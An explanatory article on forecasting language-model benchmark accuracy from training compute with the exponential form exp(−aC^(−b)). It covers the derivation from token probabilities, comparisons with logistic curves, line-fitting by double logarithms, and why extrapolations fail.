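# Exponential curves for predicting benchmark accuracy from training compute, and where they fail

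## What does it mean to predict a benchmark score from compute?

Predicting a benchmark score from compute means estimating how well an AI model will do on a test before it is trained, using the scores of smaller models and the amount of computation the larger model's training will need. The practice grew out of work on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, training data and training computation. Most of this work concerns language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. In one common method, developers fit the curve accuracy = exp(−a·C^(−b)) to the smaller models' scores, then use it to estimate the larger model's score. Here C is the training computation, and a and b are constants estimated in the fit.

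### Compute, accuracy and loss

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It depends mainly on N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D, the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters, so C ≈ 6ND. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule to estimate that training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on nearly 4 trillion tokens takes 1.6×10^23 FLOP. Frontier models take more. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP.

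A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and accuracy is the share that a model gets right. GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems, and MBPP has 500 short programming tasks. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its score on 500 questions will typically be off by about two percentage points by chance. Multiple-choice tests also have a guess floor, the score expected from random answers, which is 25% for four-option questions.

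Loss is a finer measure than accuracy. In pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, and 1/10 gives 2.30. Some developers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of 7.4, about the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. For a benchmark question, researchers can compute the answer loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

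To isolate the effect of scale, a developer trains a model ladder, a series of models of increasing size with the same architecture and data mixture. Bhagia and colleagues used four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each on four different amounts of text. Training all sixteen models took 5.2×10^21 FLOP, about 3% of the compute used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

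Even when models of different sizes share a training recipe, each size still has to be tuned, and careless tuning can hide the trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With 4 combinations no law was visible, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law appeared but extrapolated weakly, and with 256 it was accurate. An uneven trend across model sizes may therefore reflect the tuning more than the effect of scale.

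### The power law for loss

On a well-tuned ladder, loss falls along a smooth curve:

L = αC^(−β) + γ

The term γ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because text is partly unpredictable. The other term shrinks as compute grows, at a rate set by β. If α = 0.8, β = 0.3 and γ = 1.8, and C is counted in multiples of the smallest model's compute, then the smallest model has a loss of 2.60. The loss falls to 2.20 with 10 times the compute, 2.00 with 100 times and 1.90 with 1,000 times. Each tenfold increase roughly halves the gap to 1.8, so it reduces the loss by less than the previous one did.

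Kaplan and others showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably in this way over many orders of magnitude. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published the version most used today in 2022, with separate terms for parameters N and training data D: L = γ + A/N^ι + B/D^κ. Compute C is proportional to N times D, and the best split of a fixed compute budget keeps the two shrinking terms in a constant ratio. The two terms then combine into one proportional to 1/C^β, where β = ικ/(ι+κ). If both exponents are 0.6, β is 0.3, as in the example above. The derivation assumes that every model on the ladder splits its budget in this way, and a law in C alone can go wrong when some do not.

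A loss law can hold well beyond the range of compute it was fitted to. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted one to models of particle-physics data, all trained with less than 10^19 FLOP, and then predicted the loss of five larger models that were not used in the fit. The largest used 113 times the compute of any model in the fit, and all five predictions were within one percent of the measured loss. But an error of one percent can be large relative to the loss that is still reducible. In the example above, the model with a thousand times the compute has a loss of 1.90, of which only 0.10 is still reducible, so a one percent error equals nearly a fifth of the reducible loss.

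Benchmark scores change less regularly with scale than validation loss does. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how validation loss follows smooth power laws, while performance on individual tasks improves steadily, levels off or gets worse.

### The forecasting task

*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as using the compute and benchmark accuracy of existing models to predict the accuracy of a target model trained with much more compute. The goal is to find the rule with the smallest average error over a range of benchmarks. In practice, this means choosing a formula, fitting its constants to the smaller models' scores, and evaluating it at the target's compute. Xu and colleagues trained nine models, from 122 million to about 70 billion parameters, and used the eight smaller ones to forecast the largest model's accuracy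 on eight benchmarks.

There are two ways to predict a benchmark score from compute. A direct fit, which Xu and colleagues call "end-to-end performance-compute prediction", uses a single curve from compute to accuracy, such as the exponential. A loss-first forecast predicts the target model's loss from its compute, then converts that loss into a score with a second curve, usually an S-shaped one. Loss changes smoothly with compute, so it provides a regular trend to extrapolate even when scores are noisy. However, the conversion must also hold at the larger scale, and any error in the predicted loss carries over into the score.

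A forecast's error measures how well it did, and its extrapolation factor measures how hard it was. This factor is the target model's compute divided by that of the largest model in the fit. For Xu and colleagues it was about 27, from roughly 1.4×10^23 to 3.8×10^24 FLOP. For Bhagia and colleagues, whose largest fitted model used about 2×10^21 FLOP, it was around 80 for one target and 200 for the other. Errors from papers with such different factors are not directly comparable. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) measured how error depends on this factor for one set of models on one benchmark, and found the forecasts useful only when the largest fitted model's compute was within about two orders of magnitude of the target's.

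The percentage-point error is the absolute difference between predicted and actual accuracy, both in percent. A forecast of 62% for a model that scores 58% is off by 4 points. Some papers instead report relative error, which is that difference divided by the actual score, and the two measures can give very different impressions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports errors of 1.5 points on the coding benchmark LBPP and 1.9 points on the science questions of ARC-Easy. The relative error was much larger on LBPP, at 13% compared with 2%, because scores there were much lower.

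### Why a good fit can forecast badly

Fitting a curve means choosing the constants that bring it close to known scores, and extrapolating means using it to predict scores at compute levels where none have been measured. A good fit is weak evidence that the extrapolation will be accurate, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, score 40%, 50% and 60%. A straight line that rises 10 points per tenfold increase passes through all three exactly. So does an S-shaped curve on which the odds of a correct answer grow by half with each tenfold increase (2 to 3, then 1 to 1, then 3 to 2). No check on the three scores can tell the curves apart. Their forecasts, though, drift away from each other:

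| Compute beyond the largest fitted model | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 70% | 69% |
| 100 times | 80% | 77% |
| 1,000 times | 90% | 84% |
| 10,000 times | 100% | 88% |

Noise in real data adds to this ambiguity. Lourie and colleagues estimated the same loss law several times, each time from a fresh sample of 128 training runs on small models. The curves agreed near the data and spread apart farther from it, mostly because the estimates of the irreducible loss γ varied widely. The losses of small models barely constrain γ because these models are on the steep part of the curve, where γ matters little, but γ makes up most of the loss at large scale.

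A more flexible formula can fit small models better and still predict larger ones worse. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, compared the exponential form, which has two adjustable constants, with a broken power law (BNSL), which joins several power laws smoothly and has six constants in their version. The broken power law fitted the small models better, with an average R² (the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for) of 0.993 against 0.986. On the larger models its average error was higher, at 2.0 points against 1.5, though this difference is modest and the extrapolation factor was at most 6.7. Holding back the largest models and measuring how well a curve predicts their scores, as they did, is a sounder check than its fit to the small ones.

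### Who wants the forecast

The most obvious reason to predict a benchmark score is that training is expensive. Xu and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model took 52,800 hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips and that the hours for their other models scale with compute, which puts the 70-billion-parameter model at about four million hours. Before committing that much, a developer would like to know whether the model will perform well enough. Forecasts also help with smaller choices. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, point out that much of model development consists of comparing architectures, training data and recipes, and that developers ultimately care about performance on tasks. Loss alone is a poor guide to that performance, since models with similar loss can differ sharply in what they can do.

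Safety teams also care about predicting scores, because a reliable forecast on, say, a hacking benchmark would give a company time to prepare its safeguards before the model exists. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki made the case for tracking loss. On the company's main evaluation text, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since gone below 0.8, where strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared. Nobody could have predicted that those abilities would appear at those values. Anthropic also hopes that a better understanding of how it produces models will let it relate inputs such as compute to outputs such as capabilities, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

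### The shape of a typical score curve

Suppose we plot accuracy against training compute, with each step along the horizontal axis marking a tenfold increase. On a hard benchmark, the curve is flat for the first several steps because models score zero or no better than guessing. Accuracy then rises steeply, and may go from 5% to 60% within a step or two. After that it levels off towards a maximum, which is often below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key.

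Each stretch is hard to forecast for a different reason. In the near-zero regime, the scores contain almost no information about when the rise will start. Krajewski and colleagues excluded from their fits any run that scored within five points of chance, because such results were too erratic. During the sharp rise, a small error in estimating where the curve turns upward causes a large error in the predicted score. In saturation, the smaller models' scores may contain little information about where the levelling off begins.

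A developer can seldom avoid all three by picking a convenient benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release. The tests that still separate the strongest models are therefore hard, and Patel and colleagues observe that small models can all have indistinguishable scores on hard reasoning tasks. A ladder of small models is thus often least informative on the benchmarks whose results a developer would most like to know in advance.

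## Why would accuracy follow an exponential formula?

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and the loss on that answer measures how likely the model was to write it. If the loss falls with compute along a power law, as pretraining loss does, then the chance of a correct answer is an exponential function of that power law. The formula also includes an allowance for lucky guesses.

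### From token probabilities to a pass rate

Suppose the correct answer to a question is a string of three tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.9, the second 0.8 once the first is in place, and the third 0.7 once both are. The chance that it writes the whole string is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The losses on the three tokens are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.357, which add up to 0.685. That sum is the answer loss, and exp(−0.685) is again 0.50. The same holds for any answer, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

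P(answer) = exp(−answer loss)

Answer loss here is the total loss over all the answer's tokens, while pretraining loss is the average per token, so a model is much less likely to get a long answer exactly right. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it writes a 5-token answer correctly 59% of the time and a 50-token answer 0.5% of the time.

The next step is an assumption about the world. If answer loss follows the power law αC^(−β) + γ, then

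pass rate = exp(−αC^(−β) − γ)

If α = 4, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, with C in multiples of the smallest model's compute, the smallest model has an answer loss of 4.1 and a pass rate of 1.7%. With 100 times the compute the pass rate is 33%, and with 10,000 times it is 70%. The pass rate can never exceed exp(−0.1), or about 90%, because γ does not shrink as compute grows.

On a multiple-choice test a model can also be right by luck. Suppose it knows the answer with probability p and otherwise picks at random, with a chance g of being right. Its expected score is p + (1−p)g, which rearranges to g + (1−g)p. Putting the pass rate in for p gives the full exponential form:

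y = g + (1−g)·exp(−aC^(−b) − c)

With four options, the pass rates of 1.7% and 70% in the example become scores of 26% and 78%. When g and c are both zero, the formula simplifies to accuracy = exp(−aC^(−b)).

The letters change from α, β and γ to a, b and c because a direct fit estimates the constants from benchmark scores, without measuring answer loss. The derivation gives a reason to expect this shape of curve, but fitting the curve doesn't test whether a, b and c match how loss actually falls.

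### Where the formula came from

An early version is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It concerns HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems that a program grades by running tests on the model's code. For groups of problems of similar difficulty, OpenAI found that

−mean(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

held approximately. The report offers this as an observed pattern, with no derivation. It covers only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts, since very low pass rates are hard to estimate and the logarithm of zero is infinite. It also averages the logarithms, which is not the same as averaging the scores. For two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10%, the formula describes the geometric mean, 30%, while the benchmark score is 50%.

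The reasoning behind the formula appeared the same year, in a reply to earlier work on emergence. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that a sudden jump in ability often results from how answers are scored. They assumed that a model with N parameters has a loss per token of (N/c)^α, with α negative. Its probability of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and its probability of getting L tokens right is that probability raised to the power L. If the probability per token rises gradually from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy on a five-token answer rises from 3% to 59%.

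They presented the power law as an illustration and acknowledged that raising per-token accuracy to the power L assumes tokens are independent, which is not really true. But when they tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two arithmetic tasks, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, which matched their main prediction.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, avoided assuming that tokens are independent by conditioning each token on the ones before it. They gave every token its own power law, with its own coefficient, exponent and irreducible loss. They then set the irreducible losses to zero, on the grounds that a strong enough model could pass the question, and gave all the tokens the same exponent. The formula reduces to exp(−cN^(−α)), where c is the sum of the tokens' coefficients. This c multiplies the power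 of N and is unrelated to the ceiling term above. Hu and colleagues trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of the parameter count N. An exponent of 0.4 in parameters is therefore 0.2 in compute for their models, which matters when comparing exponents across papers.

In 2025, Xu and colleagues at ByteDance derived the version with a guess floor and a ceiling term as a theorem. The theorem also includes a correction for averaging over questions of unequal difficulty, but the formula they fit omits that correction.

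Krajewski and colleagues arrived at nearly the same curve by fitting data. A plain power law for accuracy bends downward everywhere, but scores on some of their benchmarks curved upward at low compute and flattened later. When they plotted minus the logarithm of accuracy against compute on logarithmic axes, the points fell close to a straight line. That gives −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale the score to (Q−g)/(1−g), which amounts to fitting g + (1−g)·exp(−A/C^α). Their main formula has no ceiling term because they assume that unlimited compute would bring perfect accuracy, though an appendix adds one for benchmarks with faulty questions. They say they cannot explain the mechanism. Their result still gives the formula some support, because they reached it without starting from the derivation.

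| Source | Year | Name for the formula | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | approximate power law | −mean(log pass rate) = αC^(−k) | a group of similar problems |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 2023 | none | exp(−(N/c)^α)^L, α < 0 | exact answers of L tokens |
| Hu and colleagues | 2023 | task scaling law | exp(−cN^(−α)) | pass rate over many sampled answers |
| Xu and colleagues | 2025 | performance scaling law; "exponential" for the wider family | g + (1−g)·exp(−aC^(−b) − c) | accuracy on a group of similar questions |
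| Krajewski and colleagues | 2025 | power law of log accuracy | −log Q = A/C^α | accuracy on a whole benchmark |

"Exponential" and "power law" describe the same formula here. The negative logarithm of accuracy follows a power law in training compute C, so accuracy is the exponential of a negative power law, exp(−aC^(−b)). Xu and colleagues use both terms, and in one comparison call this formula the "direct power law".

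Xu and colleagues cite *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) as the source of their exponential baseline, but that paper predicts answer loss first and then converts it into a score, and neither step uses the exponential form. To estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match another model's score, Xiao and colleagues trained six sizes of model, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted answer loss as aN^(−α) + bD^(−β), where D is the number of training tokens. Most of these models scored no better than chance on the benchmarks, so the researchers added stronger open-source models and used an S-shaped curve to convert answer loss into a score. Elsewhere in their paper, Xu and colleagues correctly describe this method as going through answer loss. The citation therefore doesn't settle which version of the exponential form their baseline used,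 in particular whether it had a guess floor or a ceiling term.

Samir Gadre and colleagues published a different exponential in 2024, error = ε − k·exp(−γL), which predicts a model's average benchmark error from its loss on general text, L. The formula does not include compute and belongs to the second step of a loss-first forecast.

### What the derivation assumes

The step from token probabilities to exp(−answer loss) is exact. Everything after it depends on five assumptions:

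1. Answer loss falls as a power law in compute.
2. All tokens and all questions improve at the same rate, meaning that they share the exponent b.
3. Each question has exactly one correct answer string.
4. The score on a question equals the chance of sampling that string.
5. Guessing raises the score linearly, from g when the model knows nothing to 1 when it is certain.

#### Does answer loss follow a power law?

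The evidence that answer loss falls steadily with compute is good, but the evidence that it follows a power law is weaker. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely the model's log-probability for the correct option tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Many other smooth curves would produce correlations just as high, so this result supports the direction of the trend but doesn't establish its formula.

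*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports evidence against the assumption. On two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct choice began to improve only after pretraining loss had dropped below a certain value. A power law could still hold, because the exponential of the negative loss also stays low for a while and then climbs when the loss falls smoothly. But small models may not reveal the trend even when a smoother measure replaces accuracy.

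Xu and colleagues object to Xiao and colleagues' method, arguing that answer loss is about as hard to predict as the score because it can also change suddenly and varies with the difficulty of the question. But their own theorem assumes that answer loss follows a power law. These positions are compatible only if the law applies to groups of questions that behave alike, which is how Xu and colleagues use it.

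#### Do all tokens improve at the same rate?

A sum of power laws with different exponents is not a power law. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with losses of 2C^(−0.5) and 0.5C^(−0.1), where C is compute relative to the smallest model. Their total loss is 2.5 for the smallest model, 0.52 with 100 times the compute and 0.22 with 10,000 times. The first hundredfold increase divides the total by nearly five, but the second divides it by little more than two, because the second token's loss falls more slowly and makes up a growing share of the total, reaching about nine-tenths at 10,000 times the compute.

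Hu and colleagues proved the general version for multi-step reasoning. If each step's success rate follows the exponential form but the exponents differ, the success rate of the whole chain grows ever more slowly than a single exponential form would predict. A curve fitted to small models will then tend to overestimate the scores of larger ones. A related problem arises when a benchmark averages over questions on which accuracy improves at different rates.

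#### What if there are several ways to be right?

For a question such as "What is the capital of France?" a single short string may carry nearly all the probability of a correct answer. A programming problem has many correct solutions, and the answer loss on a reference solution covers only one of them. Even a single correct string can be produced by several token sequences. Hu and colleagues point out that GPT-4's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can build the string "123" in three different ways. The true pass rate is the sum of the probabilities of all correct token sequences, so exp(−answer loss) underestimates it.

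They also fitted pass rate directly to loss on the reference answers. The slopes were 0.96 on Date Understanding, where the answer is a calendar date, 0.43 on Emoji Movie, where the model reasons briefly before naming a film, and 0.22 and 0.23 on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, for two series of models. The paper gives these fits only as proportionalities, most likely between minus the log of the pass rate and the loss on the reference answers. If so, the derivation predicts a slope of 1, which is close to the slope on Date Understanding but far above those on HumanEval.

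A slope of 0.22 is compatible with the formula. If minus the log of the pass rate is always the same fraction of the answer loss, the fit absorbs that fraction into a and c, and the curve keeps its shape. This may be why OpenAI and Hu et al. could both fit the exponential form to code, where the assumption of one correct string is false. The formula can fail if the fraction changes with scale, for instance because larger models spread their probability over more kinds of solution.

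Chain-of-thought answers, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the final answer, stretch the assumption further. The probability of a correct final answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning the model might write:

P(answer) = sum over all reasoning r of P(r) × P(answer given r)

A sum of exponentials does not in general reduce to a single exponential, and a model can improve by switching to a better kind of reasoning as well as by becoming more confident in the old kind. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not explain such tasks, but report that their forecasts still worked reasonably well on them.

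Patel and colleagues found that loss can be a weak guide to how well reasoning models score. They ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Loss on general web text had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the scores, where 1 would mean it ordered the models perfectly. Loss on a stronger model's worked solutions did no better, at 0.33. These models came from six families with different training recipes, so loss may well be a better guide within one ladder, which is the case that matters for the exponential form.

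#### Is the score a chance of sampling the answer?

Evaluators often use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. The model then gets a given question either right every time or wrong every time. It gets the question right exactly when every token of the correct answer is its top choice, even if the whole answer has a probability of only 0.4. Accuracy can still rise smoothly with compute because different questions switch from wrong to right at different scales, but the derivation does not cover that.

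Sampling many answers to each question and counting the correct ones brings the score closer to the theoretical quantity. Hu and colleagues do this, but Xu and colleagues object that the resulting forecasts apply only to sampled scores. Xu and colleagues' pass rates, from 100 sampled answers per question, also differ slightly from the theoretical quantity. At each step, they sample only from the most probable tokens that together make up 70% of the probability, which rules out any correct answer that needs a less likely token.

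#### Why multiple-choice scores do not fit

On many multiple-choice benchmarks, the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the options instead of having it write an answer. The question is marked correct if the right option has the highest probability. The score therefore also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and the exponential formula has no term for them.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) describe a four-option question on which the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct answer. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model scores 1. If one wrong option has all 0.6, the model scores 0. The linear guessing rule in the exponential form gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55 in both cases.

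They then found that the correlation with compute weakens once the wrong options are taken into account. On ARC Challenge, the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell from about 90% to 40% when they divided the probability of the correct option by the total for all the available options. It fell again when they scored each answer as simply right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The probabilities of right and wrong options usually rose together as compute grew, but for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over a whole benchmark, because the effect of a shift between two wrong options on the score depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right one.

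Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scoring violates their assumptions, and they left such tasks out of their tests. The linear rule behind the guess floor is crude, but the floor still helps on questions with a short list of possible answers. Removing it from their method raised the forecast error on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 0.5 to 11.7 points.

Krajewski and colleagues applied the exponential form to benchmarks that rank the options by probability, and it forecast well. On ARC Challenge, its average error was 0.7 points on the larger models they had held out. So a benchmark's average can follow the curve over a modest range even when its individual questions do not. On such tests the formula happens to fit, but the derivation gives no reason to expect it to keep fitting at larger scales.

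## What shape does the formula force on the data, and how is it fitted?

Choosing the exponential form commits a developer to one kind of curve. The constants a and b can shift the curve sideways and stretch it, but they cannot change the proportions between its slow start, its climb and its levelling off. Fitting a and b to the small models' scores therefore determines only the curve's horizontal position and how stretched it is.

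### The geometry of the curve

On a plot of accuracy against the logarithm of compute, y = exp(−aC^(−b)) is a Gompertz curve, an S-shape that climbs quickly and levels off slowly. Benjamin Gompertz proposed the curve for human mortality, and biologists later adopted it because it happened to match how many species grow, according to *Biological and statistical interpretation of size-at-age, mixed-effects models of growth*. In those uses, the horizontal axis is time rather than the logarithm of compute.

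Write u for the quantity aC^(−b), so that y = exp(−u). As compute grows, u shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 100%. The slope of the curve, in accuracy gained per tenfold increase in compute, works out as

slope = 2.30 · b · u · exp(−u)

where 2.30 is the natural logarithm of 10. The product u·exp(−u) is largest when u = 1. Accuracy is then 1/e, or about 37%, and the slope is 2.30b/2.72, or about 0.85b. With b = 0.3, the score never rises faster than about 25 percentage points per tenfold increase. The steepest point falls at a compute of a^(1/b).

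The table shows two such curves, with compute measured relative to the steepest point.

| Compute relative to the steepest point | Accuracy, b = 0.3 | Accuracy, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.04% | practically 0% |
| 1/100 | 2% | practically 0% |
| 1/10 | 14% | 2% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 10 | 61% | 78% |
| 100 | 78% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 98% |

Doubling b halves the number of tenfold steps in compute between any two accuracy levels. For example, the curve reaches 78% one tenfold step past its steepest point when b = 0.6, and two steps past it when b = 0.3. This holds on both sides of the steepest point, so b alone sets how quickly the curve begins to rise, climbs and levels off.

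The compute needed to go from 10% to 90% accuracy depends strongly on b. At 10%, u is 2.303, and at 90% it is 0.105, which is 21.85 times smaller. Since u shrinks as C^(−b), compute has to grow by a factor of 21.85^(1/b), which is about 22 for b = 1, about 480 for b = 0.5 and about 29,000 for b = 0.3.

The formula also fixes the curve's proportions. Going from 50% to 99% always takes 2.2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as going from 1% to 50%. If accuracy climbs from 1% to 50% over two tenfold increases, the formula predicts that reaching 99% will take about four and a half more. No choice of a and b can make the simple form fit a benchmark on which accuracy rises quickly through the last stretch or stalls halfway up.

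### How a logistic curve differs

The usual alternative is the logistic curve, on which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. The curve is symmetric about 50%, where it is steepest, so going from 1% to 50% accuracy takes the same multiple of compute as going from 50% to 99%.

A logistic curve with the same two constants is y = 1/(1+u). When u is small, both curves fall short of 100% by about u, so they level off together. They differ when u is large. At u = 10, the logistic curve gives 9%, while the exponential form gives 0.005%. The exponential form therefore rises from near zero far more abruptly than a logistic curve that levels off at the same rate.

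The two curves also give different predictions when fitted to low scores. Suppose one model scores 5% and another, with ten times the compute, scores 20%. The logistic curve through those two scores predicts 54% after another tenfold increase in compute and 85% after a second. The exponential curve predicts 42% and 63%.

Biologists met the same restriction long ago. *Hyperbolastic growth models* notes that the steepest point of both curves always lies at a fixed fraction of the final height. It mentions a study of alligators whose growth such fixed-shape curves may not describe adequately, because the shape of growth differed between groups. For benchmarks, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits accuracy with a different S-shaped curve, a "floored sigmoid law" whose upper limit can lie below 100%. One of its criteria for choosing a formula is low extrapolation error when fitted to small models.

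### What each constant moves

The constant a shifts the curve sideways. It equals minus the logarithm of the accuracy at C = 1, so its value depends on the unit of compute. If a = 3 and b = 0.3 with C in units of 10^21 FLOP, then a is about 6 million for the same curve when C is in plain FLOP. Values of a from different papers can be compared only if the papers use the same unit.

Xu and colleagues keep a group of questions for forecasting only if a > 1, b > 0.1 and c is at least 0 and below 1. The limit on a restricts the score at one unit of compute, so it would need to change if the unit changed. The limit on b does not depend on the unit, but it is loose, because at b = 0.1, going from 10% to 90% takes about 25 trillion times the compute.

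The fitted values of b are low on real benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues list fitted constants for twelve benchmarks, but the columns of their table appear to be mislabelled. As labelled, the exponents are between 7 and 19, which would take a model from 10% to 90% with less than a doubling of compute. The numbers make sense if column A holds exp(−b) and column alpha holds the logarithm of a. On that reading, the formula gives their largest model about 62% on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, which is roughly right. The exponents then run from 0.13 on WebQS, a set of factual questions, to 0.37 on GSM8K. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 3,900 times the compute on GSM8K and more than 20 billion times on WebQS, so in practice no developer will reach the top of the WebQS curve.

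The guess floor g raises the bottom of the curve and compresses the rest into the space above it. With g = 25%, the steepest point moves from 37% to 53%, and the slope there falls by a quarter. The ceiling term c lowers the top by multiplying the part of the curve above the floor by exp(−c). With c = 0.1 and no guess floor, the curve is steepest at 33%. With both, it runs from 25% to 93% and is steepest at 50%, as a logistic curve is, but it is still lopsided.

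A developer can usually work out g without fitting it, but the obvious value may be slightly wrong. Krajewski and colleagues trained ten tiny models with less than 10^17 FLOP each and averaged their scores on the multiple-choice tests. The average was 29% instead of 25% on ARC-Easy, where most questions have four options, and 21.5% on ARC Challenge. The difference hardly matters for a model that scores well above chance, but for a model that scores 32%, the true pass rate is 9% if g is 25% and 4% if g is 29%.

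### Fitting a straight line

Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a line:

log(−log y) = log a − b·log C

Here log is the natural logarithm. A developer plots log(−log y) against log C, and the slope of the line is −b. Two scores are enough to determine the simple form exactly. If there is a guess floor, the developer first converts each score to (y − g)/(1 − g).

Take the scores from the comparison above, 5% at C = 1 and 20% at C = 10:

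1. Minus the logarithm of 0.05 is 3.00, and minus the logarithm of 0.20 is 1.61.
2. The logarithms of those two numbers are 1.10 and 0.48, so the line falls by 0.62 per tenfold increase.
3. Dividing 0.62 by 2.30 gives b ≈ 0.27, and a is 3.00.
4. At C = 100 the line has fallen to −0.15, so u is 0.86 and the forecast is 42%.
5. At C = 1,000 it has fallen to −0.77, so u is 0.46 and the forecast is 63%.

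You can get the same answer more quickly because u shrinks by the same factor at each step. The step from 3.00 to 1.61 divides u by 1.86, and dividing by 1.86 twice more gives 0.86 and 0.46.

With more than two models, the developer fits a line to the points by ordinary linear regression. Hu and colleagues did this with model size in place of compute. They averaged each model's pass rate over the whole test set, took the double logarithm of that average, and regressed it on the logarithm of the parameter count. Krajewski and colleagues also use least squares for the simple form, because it has an exact solution and requires no optimiser settings.

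The plot can also be used to check the formula. If the line through the points gets steeper as it falls, scores are rising faster than any single exponential curve allows, and if it flattens out, they are rising more slowly. Hu and colleagues use this bend to classify benchmarks, though three or four noisy points seldom reveal one. *Statistical laws in linguistics* (2015), which discusses similar laws for word frequencies, recommends such plots for spotting patterns but says their correlation coefficient is not enough to judge whether a law holds.

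### How noise is magnified

The double logarithm stretches the ends of the accuracy scale. A small error in y shifts log(−log y) by the error divided by y·|log y|. That denominator is largest at 37%, where the curve is also steepest, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%.

An error of one percentage point therefore shifts the plotted value by about 0.22 at 1% accuracy, 0.03 at 37% and 1.0 at 99%. These are local rates. A full point up from 99% is 100%, where the double logarithm is infinite, and a full point down from 1% is 0%, where it is infinite too. (How to measure very small pass rates without getting zero is a separate problem.)

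Chance errors in a benchmark score are smaller near 0% and 100%, which partly offsets this. The last column below combines the two effects for a benchmark of 500 questions, treating the questions as independent.

| Accuracy | Shift in log(−log y) per point of error | Typical chance error in the score | Resulting shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.4 points | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 1.0 points | 0.07 |
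| 20% | 0.03 | 1.8 points | 0.06 |
| 37% | 0.03 | 2.2 points | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1.3 points | 0.14 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.4 points | 0.45 |

Random error from the limited number of questions does moderate damage on its own at the bottom and serious damage at the top. A small model's score also varies for other reasons. Xu and colleagues suspected that the last few batches of training data could push a score up or down, so they averaged each model's results with those from the checkpoints saved just before and after it. This kind of noise need not shrink as the score approaches zero, and then it is magnified in full. Krajewski and colleagues drop runs that score within five points of chance, which removes the worst of it. They lowered the margin to two points on LBPP, where five would have left too few runs to fit.

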